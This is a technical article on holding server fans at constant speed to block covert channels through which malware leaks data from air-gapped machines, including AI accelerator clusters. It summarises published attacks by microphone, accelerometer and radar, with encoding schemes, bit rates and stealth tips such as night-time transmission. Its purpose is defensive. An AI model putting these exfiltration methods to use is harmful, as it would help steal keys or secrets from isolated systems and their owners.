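# Fixed fan speeds and locked fan curves as a defence against acoustic covert channels

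## Server fans, air gaps and covert channels

Holding cooling fans at a constant speed defends against malware that uses a computer's fans to transmit stolen data. A fan makes a higher and louder sound when it spins faster, so malware that can control fan speed can send data as a pattern of tones. A nearby microphone, accelerometer or radar can pick up the pattern with no network connection to the computer. The defence is relevant to operators who cut sensitive machines off from outside networks, including clusters of AI accelerators (the processors, mostly GPUs, that train and run AI models). However, a constant fan speed wastes power when the chips are idle and leaves less margin against overheating when they are hot.

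### Air gaps and covert channels

An air gap is the isolation of a computer or cluster from every outside network, wired or wireless. Staff move data across it by hand, usually on removable drives. Military networks, financial firms and operators of critical infrastructure use air gaps. The isolation does not reliably keep malware out. *Fansmitter* (Guri, Solewicz and colleagues, 2016) cites Stuxnet and Agent.btz, which both reached isolated networks. Getting stolen data out is harder, because the malware has no network connection to send it over.

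Loudspeakers can carry data across an air gap. Researchers have built malware that records keystrokes and transmits them as near-ultrasonic sound from a laptop's speakers to another device. Secure sites therefore commonly prohibit speakers and microphones, and some also disable the motherboard's audio support in case somebody plugs in a speaker by accident. These measures add an "audio gap" to the air gap. Guri and colleagues showed that malware can still transmit data acoustically without speakers by using the cooling fans, which almost every computer needs.

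A covert channel is a path by which malware deliberately sends data out through something not meant for communication. For example, malware could speed a server's fans up and slow them down to spell out an encryption key. This requires malware on the isolated computer and a receiver close enough to pick up the signal, such as a phone that the attacker has also infected. A side channel is an unintended physical signal from which an observer infers something, with no sender involved. Somebody who hears a rack's fans speed up at midnight and concludes that a large job has started is using a side channel. Here, "fan channel" means any covert channel that encodes data in changes of fan speed, whatever sensor receives it.

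### From temperature sensor to fan

A continuous control loop sets the speed of a server fan. Sensors measure the temperature of the processors, the memory and the incoming air. The baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board, collects the readings and looks up the fan speed in a fan curve, which maps temperatures to speeds.

The BMC then sends each fan a control signal that switches rapidly between high and low. What matters is the signal's duty cycle, which Intel defines as the percentage of time the signal is high in each pulse. A higher duty cycle makes the fan turn faster. The switching itself is very quick: the specification *4 Wire PWM Controlled Fans* sets a target of 25,000 pulses a second, above the range of human hearing. ("PWM", for pulse-width modulation, is the name of the technique, and makers often write "70% PWM" for a duty cycle of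 70%.)

A separate wire carries a tachometer signal from the fan back to the controller. Under the same specification, the fan produces two pulses per revolution, so a fan at 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) turns 50 times a second and produces 100 pulses. The controller measures the time between pulses to calculate the fan's actual speed, as Texas Instruments' *Fan Controller Overview* explains. If the fan is running slower than intended, the controller can raise the duty cycle.

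In OpenBMC, an open-source firmware project for BMCs, the *phosphor pid control* design divides a server into zones, each with its own control loop for a group of fans and the temperatures that govern them. Each loop reads the temperature sensors once a second and adjusts the fans ten times a second to bring them to the desired speed.

Dell's PowerEdge XE9780, an air-cooled server with eight GPUs, uses two methods to control its fans (Dell, 2025). Open-loop control sets fan speed from the server's hardware configuration and the temperature of the incoming air. Closed-loop control uses component temperatures, so fan speed responds to the heat the components are producing. Only the closed loop links fan speed to the computer's workload, and therefore to any software that can make the chips work harder.

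### Desktop PCs and accelerator servers

Most public knowledge of fan channels comes from work on desktop PCs, which are cooled quite differently from accelerator servers. A desktop typically has fans in the power supply, on the case, on the main processor and sometimes on the graphics card. Each mainly cools its own part of the machine and runs at a few hundred to a few thousand rpm. The power supply fan usually has an internal controller that software cannot reach, so Guri and colleagues left that fan out and concentrated on the processor and case fans.

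An air-cooled accelerator server has banks of small, fast fans that push air through the whole chassis from front to back. The SR680a V4 from Lenovo, which holds eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs rated at 1,100 watts each, has 21 of them:

- Six 60 mm fans at the front cool the main processors, the memory and the rear expansion slots. Their peak speed is 20,900 rpm.
- Fifteen 80 mm fans at the rear cool the GPUs, the drives and the switches that connect them. Their peak speed is 19,500 rpm.

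Each fan has two rotors, and each of the eight power supplies has its own two-rotor fan, so one server has 58 rotors in total. Dell's machine has a similar layout, with five fans in the middle and fifteen at the rear.

Each bank of fans cools all the components in its path. No GPU has its own fan, so a single hot GPU can speed up fans that also cool its seven neighbours. The processors and the GPUs, however, sit behind separate banks.

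NVIDIA lists its eight-GPU server, the DGX B300, at 14.5 kilowatts in a box 44 cm high, with an airflow of 1,500 cubic feet (about 42 cubic metres) per minute at a 70% duty cycle. A technician who pulls out a failed fan has 30 seconds to insert the new one before the server risks overheating, according to NVIDIA's *Rear Fan Module Replacement*. Liquid-cooled racks depend on fans far less because a fluid carries away most of their heat.

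### Blade pass frequency

A fan's main tone comes from its blades sweeping past the fixed parts around them. The pitch of that tone is the blade pass frequency:

blade pass frequency (Hz) = number of blades × rpm ÷ 60

A seven-bladed desktop fan turning at 1,000 rpm makes a low hum at its blade pass frequency, which is 7 × 1,000 ÷ 60, or about 117 Hz. Guri and colleagues recorded such a fan and found the peak at around 120 Hz. They put the blade pass frequencies of typical computer fans between 100 and 600 Hz, well within human hearing.

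*High Airflow, Counter Rotating Fan "San Ace 80" 9CRB Type* (Nakamura, Nishimaki and Miyazawa, 2016) gives figures for an 80 mm server fan from the Japanese maker Sanyo Denki. Its inlet rotor turns at 14,600 rpm at full duty cycle and 2,000 rpm at 20%. The maker calls this rotor a "3-impeller". If that means three blades, the tone is 730 Hz (3 × 14,600 ÷ 60) at full duty cycle and 100 Hz at 20%.

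The outlet rotor of a counter-rotating fan adds its own tone. The two rotors share an axis but turn in opposite directions, often at different speeds and with different numbers of blades. The outlet rotor of the 80 mm model turns at 12,200 rpm, and a 40 mm server fan in Sanyo Denki's *The key to survival is "improved cooling efficiency"* has five blades on the intake side and four on the exhaust. Every fan also produces fainter tones, called harmonics, at multiples of the blade pass frequency, and a broad hiss from turbulent air.

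The formula matters for security because the tone's frequency is proportional to the fan's speed. For the inlet rotor at full speed, a 1% change is 146 rpm and shifts the tone by 7.3 Hz. Someone who controls the fan speed can therefore set the pitch, and a listener can work out the speed by measuring it.

### The fan laws

Speed also determines how much air a fan moves, how much power it takes and how loud it is. Engineers estimate these effects with a set of scaling rules known as the fan laws, which Comair Rotron's *Establishing Cooling Requirements* sets out for a given fan in air of constant density. If *r* is the new speed divided by the old one, the laws give the following results:

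| Quantity | Rule | 20% faster (*r* = 1.2) | Half speed (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airflow | multiply by *r* | 1.20 times | 0.50 times |
| Pressure | multiply by *r*² | 1.44 times | 0.25 times |
| Power | multiply by *r*³ | 1.73 times | 0.125 times |
| Sound level | add 50·log₁₀(*r*) | 4 dB more | 15 dB less |

A fan's sound power grows with roughly the fifth power of its speed. Decibels are ten times the base-10 logarithm of a power ratio, so multiplying the speed by *r* raises the sound level by about 50 log₁₀ *r* dB. A fan that runs 20% faster radiates about 2.5 times the sound power (1.2⁵), or about 4 dB more.

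The power rule matters most for a fixed speed, because a fan's power draw rises with the cube of its speed. Running fans 20% faster than necessary moves 20% more air but uses 73% more power. An operator who picks one constant speed has to pick it for the hottest conditions the server will meet, so the fans use more power than necessary in all other conditions.

The laws are approximations, and the data sheet for the 80 mm Sanyo Denki fan fits some of them better than others. Between 20% and 100% duty cycle, the speed of both rotors rises by a factor of 7.3. Maximum airflow rises by a factor of 7.9, close to the rule, and maximum pressure by a factor of 53, almost exactly the square of 7.3. Electrical power rises from 2.04 to 110.4 watts, a factor of 54, where the cube rule predicts 389. This is probably because the rule covers the power needed to turn the blades, while the motor and its electronics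 draw some current however slowly the fan turns. The rated sound level rises by 56 dB, against a predicted 43 dB. Part of that gap probably comes from the measurement scale, which gives less weight to low-pitched sound, much as the ear does, and so lowers a slow fan's rating further. The cube rule is a fair guide for speed changes of 10% or 20%, but it overestimates the power saved by running a fan very slowly.

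### Three ways to set fan speed

A server's firmware can leave fan speed open to software, tie it to temperature alone, or hold it constant.

**Automatic control that software can override** is usual on PCs and common on servers. The fan curve sets the speed until a program takes over. On a desktop, that program can run in the operating system if it has a driver for the monitoring chip. Murenin and Boutaba (2010), in *Quiet Computing with BSD*, built such a driver to make PCs quieter. When the user sets a duty cycle, the chip switches from automatic to manual mode. On servers, the command goes to the BMC. OpenBMC's fan-control software accepts a command that puts a zone into manual mode, and the zone stays there until another command returns it to automatic. These functions have legitimate uses, such as testing and noise reduction, but malware that gains access to them can set fan speeds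 directly.

**A locked fan curve** prevents software on the server from changing the curve or commanding a speed, so only the firmware's rule sets the fan speed. That speed still follows temperature, which depends on how hard the chips are working.

**A fixed speed** breaks the link with temperature as well, because the fans run at the same speed whatever the load. Firmware can hold either the duty cycle or the measured speed constant. OpenBMC's *PID Control Tuning & Logging* describes an option for holding the measured speed, meant for engineers tuning the controller, that reads a target such as 4,000 or 5,000 rpm from a text file on the BMC and adjusts the fans towards it. For a fixed speed to work as a security measure, software on the server must also be unable to change it, since malware that could rewrite the target could use the fans to transmit again.

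| Setting | Can software on the server command a speed? | Does speed follow temperature? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, open to override | Yes | Yes, until software takes over |
| Locked fan curve | No | Yes |
| Fixed speed | No | Only in an emergency |

The emergency override in the last row is a firmware rule that protects the hardware by raising fan speed when a temperature passes a set limit or a fan fails. OpenBMC has a related mechanism, a failsafe mode with its own duty cycle. According to OpenBMC's *How to Configure Phosphor-pid-control*, fans in this mode normally run at the failsafe value or the value calculated from temperature, whichever is higher. A build option keeps them at the failsafe value even when the calculated value is higher.

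## How fan speed carries data, and how fast

Malware that controls a fan's speed can send data one bit at a time by switching between just two speeds, the slower for 0 and the faster for 1. Researchers have sent data this way at rates from 3 bits per minute to 6 bits per second. Those rates are high enough to leak an encryption key in minutes, but far too low to leak the weights of a large AI model (the numbers it learned in training).

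### Pitch and loudness

A receiver with a microphone can read bits encoded in the pitch of the fan's sound (frequency-shift keying) or in its loudness (amplitude-shift keying).

Pitch usually carries data better than loudness. When a seven-bladed fan goes from 4,000 to 4,250 rpm, its blade pass frequency rises from 467 to 496 Hz, which simple software can detect. The fan laws predict that the same change makes the fan only about 1.3 dB louder, which background noise can easily hide. Guri and colleagues, whose Fansmitter malware could use either method, found that pitch was faster and more resistant to noise. They used loudness for cases where the attacker does not know the type of fan and so cannot predict its tones.

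The receiver starts without reference sound levels for 0 and 1. Loudness also falls with distance, so a phone in the pocket of someone walking away could register a 1 as a 0. Fansmitter therefore begins each block of data with the fixed pattern 1010, so the receiver can measure both levels. Each block has 4 bits of pattern and 12 bits of data, so a quarter of the transmission carries no stolen information.

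Guri and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to go unnoticed could transmit at night, use low tones of about 140 to 170 Hz, or choose two fan speeds so close together that the change blends into the background noise.

### Why fans are slow transmitters

A fan cannot jump from one speed to another, because its rotor has inertia. To a first approximation:

transition time = moment of inertia × change in speed ÷ net torque

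The moment of inertia measures how strongly the rotor resists a change in its spin. It depends on the rotor's mass and on how far that mass lies from the axis. When the fan speeds up, the net torque is the motor's torque minus the torque from air drag. When the fan slows down, much of the braking torque comes from drag, which weakens as the speed falls.

The fan may also have to hold its new speed for a while so that the receiver can measure it. Guri and colleagues estimate the total time as:

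time for *n* bits ≈ *n* × (transition time + hold time)

If the fan takes 4 seconds to change speed and does not hold the new speed before the next bit, it sends 15 bits a minute. Runs of equal bits, during which the fan keeps its speed, save no time. The receiver counts bits by the clock, so every bit needs a time slot long enough for a change of speed.

An attacker can shorten the transition between two fan speeds by choosing speeds that are closer together, but the difference is then harder to detect. The channel's data rate therefore depends heavily on how sensitive the receiver is.

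### Microphones

For the 2016 Fansmitter tests, Guri and colleagues used a Dell OptiPlex 9020 desktop as the transmitter and a Samsung Galaxy S4 phone as the receiver. The room was a computer lab with seven workstations, several network switches and a running air conditioner. In each test, the desktop sent eight alternating bits, coded by pitch.

| Distance | Fan speeds (rpm) | Tones received (Hz) | Hold time | Time for 8 bits | Reported rate |
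|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1,000 and 1,600 | 145 and 170 | 10 s | 180 s | 3 bits a minute |
| 1 m | 4,000 and 4,250 | 495 and 525 | none | 32 s | 15 bits a minute |
| 4 m | 2,000 and 2,500 | 261 and 294 | none | 52 s | 10 bits a minute |
| 8 m | 4,100 and 4,500 | 480 and 527 | none | 48 s | 10 bits a minute |

(The caption for the last test gives the distance as 8 m and the accompanying text gives it as 4 m. The abstract also claims transmission at up to 8 m.)

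These figures show the effect of inertia, as the test with the smallest step was the fastest. Dividing each time by eight and subtracting the hold time gives a transition of about 4 seconds for a step of 250 rpm, 6 seconds for 400 rpm, 6.5 seconds for 500 rpm and 12.5 seconds for 600 rpm.

In the tests, an ordinary phone could distinguish two fan speeds across a room with normal background noise. However, eight alternating bits are an easy message to decode, and Guri and colleagues gave no error rates for longer messages. The tones in the slowest test also did not match the 117 and 187 Hz that the formula predicts for a seven-bladed fan, so a fan's sound may be less predictable at low speed.

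In the 2020 journal version, Guri and colleagues tested processor, graphics-card and case fans at distances of 1 to 8 m and reached 60 bits a minute per fan, four times the earlier maximum. *GPU-FAN* (2022), which focuses on graphics-card fans, describes malware that changes fan speed too slightly for users to notice and a phone or laptop that picks up the changes from several metres away. A speaker also demonstrated a security-industry proof of concept in RSAC Conference's *Air Gap Hopping with Musical Fans*.

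### Vibration

Fans also shake whatever they stand on, so banning microphones does not close the fan channel. No rotor is perfectly balanced, and the uneven mass pulls on the bearing once per revolution. The vibration frequency in hertz is therefore the speed in rpm divided by 60, whatever the number of blades. A fan at 3,000 rpm vibrates at 50 Hz.

In *AiR-ViBeR*, Guri (2020) picked up this vibration with the accelerometer of a Samsung Galaxy S10 lying on the same desk as the computer. Guri noted that apps could read the accelerometer without asking the user's permission, and that a web page could read it too. An attacker might therefore only need to lure an employee to a malicious page, without installing anything on the phone.

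The fan ran at 3,030 rpm between bits, rose to 3,260 rpm for a 1 and dropped to 2,600 rpm for a 0. It held each bit's speed for half a second, then returned to 3,030 rpm for 1.5 seconds, so the channel carried half a bit per second.

Guri measured errors with random data, a harder test than the one in the 2016 Fansmitter paper. With one desktop, the phone made no errors at up to 90 cm, got 8.1% of bits wrong at 110 cm, none at 140 cm and 2.7% at 160 cm. With a second desktop, it got 5.6% wrong at 30 cm and none at the other distances, up to 110 cm. Errors did not rise steadily with distance, because the desk strengthens the vibration in some places and weakens it in others. Guri concluded that an error rate close to zero is possible out to about 1.2 to 1.5 m.

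Guri controlled the case fan with a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, placed inside the PC and wired to the fan's control pin. The experiment shows that the vibration can carry data, but not that malware on those PCs could have controlled the fan as precisely through the motherboard. The processor fan was a much weaker source than the case fan, and a phone could detect it only on the computer's case or within about 5 cm.

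### Radar

The fastest fan channel uses radio waves. In *SpiralSpy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) aimed a 24 GHz radar at computer fans. The moving blades shift the frequency of the waves they reflect, and the pattern of shifts depends on the fan's speed. The team trained a classifier on recordings of fans at known speeds to estimate the duty cycle to the nearest 1%. The radar weighed 45.5 grams and cost less than $100 to make.

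That precision let Li and colleagues use a duty cycle of 50% for a 0 and 51% for a 1. The difference is 48 rpm on a graphics-card fan with a top speed of 4,800 rpm, and 12 rpm on a processor cooler with a top speed of 1,200 rpm. A fan took about 0.3 seconds to make such a change, so it could send one bit every half second, or 2 bits per second. Three fans sending different bits at the same time reached 6 bits per second.

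Most of the improvement over Fansmitter comes from using a smaller step in fan speed, since the fans changed speed at similar rates. Fansmitter's change of 250 rpm in 4 seconds is about 60 rpm per second, while Li and colleagues' change of 12 to 48 rpm in 0.3 seconds is 40 to 160 rpm per second. Li and colleagues also report that people cannot hear a 1% change in fan speed and that it alters the fan's power consumption by less than 0.01%.

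Short messages travel more slowly than the headline rate. The computer's own cooling control also changes the fan speed, so SpiralSpy marks the start and end of each message with large swings that the receiver can recognise. These swings took about 34 seconds in total on average. A 42-bit password therefore took about a minute with one fan or three, although the data alone needs only 21 seconds at 2 bits per second. The overhead hardly matters for longer messages. A 3,600-bit image took 31 minutes with one fan and 11 with three.

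Li and colleagues tested 71 devices with fans: 20 graphics cards, 20 processor coolers, 20 small connected devices such as Raspberry Pi computers, and 11 others, including case fans. The radar identified the speed correctly 99.99% of the time for the graphics cards and 99.9% for the processor coolers. Accuracy was lower for the small devices, at 92.79%, because their fans are under 30 mm across and reflect less. Accuracy stayed above 99% at 8 m, and the radar also worked through a 20 cm thick wall from 70 cm away. Accuracy fell below 80% when the radar was more than 60 degrees to one side of the fan.

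An error rate under 1% does little to protect a stolen key. In the real-world trials with text files, the receiver got 99.4% of bits right. At that rate, a 256-bit key would arrive with one or two wrong bits on average. Only about 2.8 million keys differ from the received one in three bits or fewer, and a computer can try them all quickly if the attacker has a way to test them.

### From desktop fans to server racks

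None of these papers reports a test on a rack of accelerator servers. Fansmitter's 2016 tests and AiR-ViBeR used desktop PCs, GPU-FAN used graphics-card fans, and SpiralSpy used mostly individual PC components and small devices. The published rates are therefore only a rough guide to how fast malware could send data in an AI cluster.

Some differences would help the attacker. Server fans are louder than desktop fans, and a whole bank can change speed together. If all fifteen rear fans in Lenovo's eight-GPU server carried the same bit, the combined sound would be about 12 dB louder than one fan alone. That would extend the range but not raise the bit rate.

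Other differences would work against the attacker. GPU-FAN's method does not carry over directly to GPUs cooled by shared banks of fans, and a BMC that controls its fans in zones gives the attacker fewer separate channels than there are fans. A machine hall is also far noisier than an office, and racks full of metal block a radar's line of sight. It is not yet known how quickly a server fan can make a small, accurate change in speed. At full speed, a 1% step on Lenovo's 60 mm fans is about 209 rpm, many times the step that SpiralSpy used on desktop fans, but the Lenovo fans have smaller rotors and powerful motors, which may help them change speed quickly.

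### Air-gap research in 2025 and 2026

Newer channels mostly use other parts of the computer. *DiskSpy* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses radar, as SpiralSpy did, but to read the tiny vibrations of hard disks. *SmartAttack* (2025) uses a smartwatch as the receiver. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) sends data by manipulating the power management of USB devices, at 0.2 to 1 bit per second. The paper compares this channel with eight earlier ones, none of which uses fans. SpiralSpy's 6 bits per second still appears to be the highest published rate for a fan channel.

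Some air-gap channels are far faster. TrojPix, which researchers at Shandong University presented in 2026, alters pixels on the screen so that the video cable emits a radio signal. It peaked at 8.1 million bits per second, according to SC Media's *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers*. That is more than a million times SpiralSpy's rate, so an operator who fixes the fan speed but leaves a video cable attached may have blocked the less dangerous channel.

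All the fan channels described here are research demonstrations. Malware found on real air-gapped networks has often relied on USB drives instead. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) cites the security company ESET's count of more than 17 attack toolkits built for such networks, and describes several that cross the air gap on removable drives.

### Keys and model weights

The threat from a fan channel depends on the size of the secret. A strong encryption key is often 256 bits long. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, enough for the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. The table gives the sending time at each published peak rate, not counting the extra bits used to mark and check blocks.

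| Receiver and test | Peak rate | 256-bit key | 1 megabyte | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone, 2016 | 15 bits a minute | 17 minutes | 1 year | 1 million years |
| Phone accelerometer, 2020 | 0.5 bits per second | 8.5 minutes | 6 months | 510,000 years |
| Microphone, 2020 | 60 bits a minute | 4.3 minutes | 3 months | 250,000 years |
| Radar, one fan | 2 bits per second | 2.1 minutes | 46 days | 130,000 years |
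| Radar, three fans | 6 bits per second | 43 seconds | 15 days | 42,000 years |

The extra bits add little time. Fansmitter needs 22 blocks of 16 bits to send a 256-bit key, which raises the time from 17 minutes to about 23. SpiralSpy's start and end markers raise its time from 43 seconds to a little over a minute.

A fan channel is therefore a threat to keys, passwords and other short secrets, which can be very valuable. For example, an attacker who already holds an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key. Malware could send a one-megabyte file only if it could transmit undisturbed for weeks. Even if the weights were compressed to a tenth of their size, sending them would take over 4,000 years at 6 bits per second.

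### Thousands of servers at once

An attacker who had infected a whole cluster could split the weights among its servers. If 10,000 servers each sent 6 bits per second and a receiver caught every bit, the total would be 60,000 bits per second, and a terabyte would take 4.2 years. Treating every fan as a separate channel gives a more extreme bound. At 2 bits per second each, the 21 fans in Lenovo's server would send 42 bits per second, and 10,000 such servers would send a terabyte in about 220 days.

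These bounds assume perfect reception, which is very unlikely because the signals would overlap. For sound, the limit comes from how finely a listener can separate tones. Two steady tones heard for *t* seconds can be told apart reliably only if they differ by at least about 1/*t* Hz, which is 2 Hz at half a second per bit.

The main tone of the 80 mm Sanyo Denki fan's inlet rotor runs from about 100 to 730 Hz, if the rotor has three blades. This range has room for 315 tones spaced 2 Hz apart. Each server needs two of them, one for 0 and one for 1, so about 157 servers could transmit at once, each at 2 bits per second. The total is around 315 bits per second, at which a terabyte would take about 800 years to send. Sending bits more slowly would allow closer spacing and more servers, but each server would send proportionally less, so the total would stay the same.

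The figure of 315 bits per second is a rough ceiling for one microphone and simple two-tone coding. Better coding or several microphones around the hall could raise it, but cooling needs would probably lower it in practice. Servers doing similar work need similar fan speeds, so malware could not spread the speeds evenly across the full range without overheating some servers. The harmonics of slow fans would also overlap the main tones of faster ones.

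Reading many fans at once by radar is difficult because SpiralSpy's classifier has to recognise every combination of bits that the fans in view might be sending. Three fans have 2³ = 8 combinations. The fifteen rear fans of one server have 2¹⁵, or 32,768, if each fan sends its own bit. Li and colleagues tested sets of three fans, but no larger sets. A radar can also sort reflections by distance, but with the 450 MHz bandwidth they used, it cannot separate objects less than about 33 cm apart in range. All fifteen fans across the back of a server could fall within that distance, and so could the fans of the servers above and below. An attacker could avoid this by aiming at a few fans on one server, but the data rate would then fall back to about 6 bits per second.

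## Holding a fan at constant speed

Malware cannot send data with a fan whose speed never changes, but few server settings hold the speed constant. Many set only a minimum, so the fan can still run faster. Even with a constant control signal, a fan's speed drifts with its supply voltage and the air around it.

### One speed, three receivers

The microphone, accelerometer and radar all respond to rotor speed. A three-bladed 80 mm fan at 10,000 rpm has a blade pass frequency of 500 Hz and shakes its mounting at 167 Hz. Its blade tips move at about 42 metres per second, which determines how far they shift the frequency of the reflected radar waves. A 1% increase in fan speed raises all three figures by 1%, so at a constant speed even a very good receiver would find no change in them.

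A sender who can choose among *n* distinguishable speeds conveys at most log₂ *n* bits with each choice. Two speeds give 1 bit, and one speed gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

A ban on phones removes the microphones and accelerometers inside them, but it does not stop a radar in the next room. A fixed fan speed works against all three receivers, but malware can also control sounds made by other parts of a server.

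### Fixed duty cycle and fixed rpm

A fan's speed can change even when its duty cycle is fixed. The motor receives roughly the supply voltage multiplied by the duty cycle, so the fan slows when the supply voltage drops. For a simple DC motor driving a fan, a 1% drop in voltage lowers the speed by a little under 1%. Accelerators draw large, rapidly changing currents. If the fans share a supply with them and its voltage sags under load, malware could change the fans' speed just by making the chips work harder.

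Changes in the air can also alter a fan's speed. A clogged filter or a failed neighbouring fan changes the resistance a fan works against, and warm air is less dense, so it drags less on the blades. NVIDIA's power and airflow figures for the DGX B300 imply that the air warms by about 17 °C inside the machine at full load, which makes it about 5% less dense by the time it reaches a fan at the back. If the motor delivers constant power, the fan's speed varies with the inverse cube root of air density, so it would rise by nearly 2%. A motor at constant voltage loses torque as it speeds up, so the rise would be closer to 1%.

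This is a rough estimate, and it does not apply to fans that regulate their own speed internally. Still, it is about the size of the step that SpiralSpy's radar could detect, so a fixed duty cycle may leave a faint, slow signal that follows the load.

Holding a fan at a fixed rpm with tachometer feedback removes most of this drift. The integral term in the controller's correction adds up past errors and keeps growing until the average error is zero, so it can cancel the slow effect of warming air almost completely. A sudden voltage sag still causes a brief dip in speed before the controller corrects it.

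Feedback also needs fine enough control over the fan. According to the README for OpenBMC's fan controller, the software interface on the first server it supported, the Quanta Q71L, took a target in rpm, but the hardware driver accepted only a duty cycle. In such a server, the BMC has to hold the speed with its own loop.

OpenBMC's example configuration expresses the duty cycle as a number from 0 to 255. One step changes the speed of the 80 mm Sanyo Denki fan's inlet rotor by about 62 rpm, which is 0.4% at full speed but 3% at the slowest setting. If the target speed lies between two steps, the loop may switch back and forth between them, and the pattern of switching could depend on the load. The rotor's inertia smooths out only fast switching.

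### How constant is constant enough?

Li and colleagues put the unavoidable error in controlling a fan's speed at around 10%, yet their radar could distinguish steps of 1%. The two figures are compatible because a fan's speed can be inaccurate but steady. A fan that always runs 10% below its nominal speed still makes a detectable step when the command changes by 1%. The speed tolerance on a fan maker's data sheet is therefore little help here, because it describes how far a fan may differ from its rated speed, not how much its speed varies from one second to the next.

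A receiver could detect changes smaller than 1% by measuring for longer. SpiralSpy's malware adjusted the duty cycle in whole percentage points, so 1% was the smallest step it could send, and the receiver classified the fan's speed from only the last 0.1 seconds of each half-second bit.

For a microphone, the limit is the 1/*t* Hz needed to separate two tones heard for *t* seconds. For the three-bladed fan's 500 Hz tone, that gives:

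| Listening time per bit | Smallest shift in tone | Change in fan speed | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 2 Hz | 0.4% (40 rpm) | 2 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 0.1 Hz | 0.02% (2 rpm) | 43 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 0.017 Hz | 0.003% (0.3 rpm) | 4.3 hours |

These figures assume that the fan is otherwise perfectly steady, but the speed of any real fan varies. Li and colleagues saw a small share of errors on processor coolers near a 30% duty cycle because the fan could not hold its speed. Such random variation hides a signal and carries no data itself.

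A fan's safety depends on whether the remaining variation in its speed follows something that malware controls, such as the processors' load, so no single percentage separates a safe fan from an unsafe one. A random wobble of 1% is harmless, but a regular shift of 0.1% whenever the GPUs are busy could leak a key if the attacker can switch it on and off quickly enough.

No published experiment appears to have measured a fan channel with the fan speeds fixed. The 2016 Fansmitter paper and SpiralSpy both discuss taking fan control away from malware, but neither reports a measurement of how much signal remains. The case for a fixed speed therefore relies on physical reasoning, and the size of any remaining signal in a real server is unknown.

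An operator could fairly easily measure how much a fixed fan's speed still changes with load. With the fans fixed, a test program would switch the accelerators between idle and full load at a regular interval, say every five minutes, while a microphone recorded the fans. Any change in speed that repeated on the same schedule would be a usable signal. Averaging over many cycles would reveal changes much smaller than the random variation in the fan's speed.

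### Where the setting can live

The easiest place to set a fan speed is the BMC's menu, where makers offer a few fan modes or thermal profiles. Administrators can also send the BMC commands through IPMI (the Intelligent Platform Management Interface), a long-established standard for managing servers, or Redfish, a newer one that uses web requests.

Manufacturers often define their own IPMI command codes for manual fan control. In ASRock Rack's *How to modify the mainboard/system fan control?*, the command for full speed ends with the hexadecimal value 64 (100 in decimal) repeated eight times. The company recommends against changing the fan table because its thermal engineers have already tuned it.

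On a server that runs OpenBMC, the operator can set a constant fan speed in the fan controller's configuration. Each zone uses the highest speed that its temperature controllers output, after applying any ceiling and minimum. One type of controller looks up the fan speed in a table of up to 20 temperatures. If every entry has the same speed and no other controller outputs a higher one, the zone's target never changes and the tachometer loop holds the fans to it. To fix the duty cycle instead, the operator can set the upper and lower limits on the fan loop's output to the same value.

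A constant-speed configuration also has to cover shutdowns. Processor and memory temperature sensors stop responding when the server is off. By default, OpenBMC treats a missing sensor as a failed one and puts the fan zone into failsafe mode. If the fans keep running and the failsafe speed differs from the fixed speed, malware can change their speed by shutting the server down. Sending data this way would be very slow and conspicuous, and OpenBMC has an option to ignore particular sensors when they are missing.

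The most tamper-resistant choice is a hardwired control signal. A small circuit feeds a constant train of pulses to the fan's control wire, and neither the BMC nor any other computer has a connection that could alter it. The BMC can still read the tachometer and report a failed fan. The Raspberry Pi in the AiR-ViBeR experiment bypassed the motherboard in the same way, but did so to vary the fan's speed.

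The circuit would also have to hold the fan's supply voltage steady, because computers can regulate fans by changing the voltage, as Li and colleagues point out. Guri and colleagues, however, describe older three-wire fans, which have no control wire, as uncontrollable. A more serious drawback in an accelerator server is that hardwiring disables the emergency override unless the designer builds one into the circuit.

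### What server makers' settings do

Dell's "minimum fan speed" setting is only a lower limit, though an operator could easily mistake it for a fixed speed. Shabbir, Henry and colleagues (2019) describe the setting in *Custom Cooling Fan Options for Dell EMC PowerEdge Servers*. At 35%, the fans never drop below a 35% duty cycle, but they speed up whenever the processors or other parts need more air. The speed is constant only at 100%.

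Dell's other main control, the fan speed offset, adds to the speed the automatic system chooses. With a small offset, the fans still follow temperature but run faster. The largest offset normally drives them to full speed. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article last updated in January 2026, lists the same kinds of control for more recent servers. On an older model, the PowerEdge R830, Dell's manual says the minimum fan speed setting has an upper limit that depends on the installed hardware and may be below 100%. If it is, that setting cannot hold the fans at a constant speed.

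Supermicro's *Fan Speeds* lists three modes. "Full" runs the fans at 100%, "Standard" runs them at 60% "by default", and "Optimal" makes them "start at" 50%, which implies that they can speed up. It is less clear whether they can in Standard, but Supermicro confirms in a support answer that fans in that mode go to full speed when a processor reaches its upper temperature limit.

"Manual" also means different things to different makers. On server boards for Ampere's Altra processors, ASRock Rack uses "Manual mode" for a static duty cycle that the operator chooses. In Tyan's *Hardware Health Configuration*, choosing "Manual" brings up a box for the minimum duty cycle, and full speed is a separate option.

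| Maker and setting | Effect | Constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Dell, minimum below 100% | Sets a floor | No |
| Dell, offset below the maximum | Adds to the automatic speed | No |
| Dell, minimum of 100% | Full speed | Yes |
| Supermicro, Optimal | Starts at 50% | No |
| Supermicro, Standard | 60% by default | Unclear |
| Supermicro, Full | Full speed | Yes |
| Tyan, Manual | Sets a floor | No |
| Tyan, Full Speed | Full speed | Yes |
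| ASRock Rack, Customized | Follows a fan table | No |
| ASRock Rack, Manual | Holds a chosen duty cycle | Yes |

Of these settings, only ASRock Rack's Manual mode clearly offers a constant speed below the maximum. With the others, the operator has to run the fans at full speed to keep their speed constant, which uses the most power and makes the most noise. HPE warned in December 2025 that vibration from its "Max Cooling" mode can reduce the throughput of spinning hard disks, and recommended setting fan minimums to 70% or less on affected servers.

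Running a fan at full speed also fixes its duty cycle rather than its rpm. A feedback loop cannot correct a slowdown at 100% because it has no higher setting, so the drift from supply voltage and warm air remains. Holding a fixed rpm requires a target somewhat below the fan's maximum, so that the loop can raise or lower the duty cycle.

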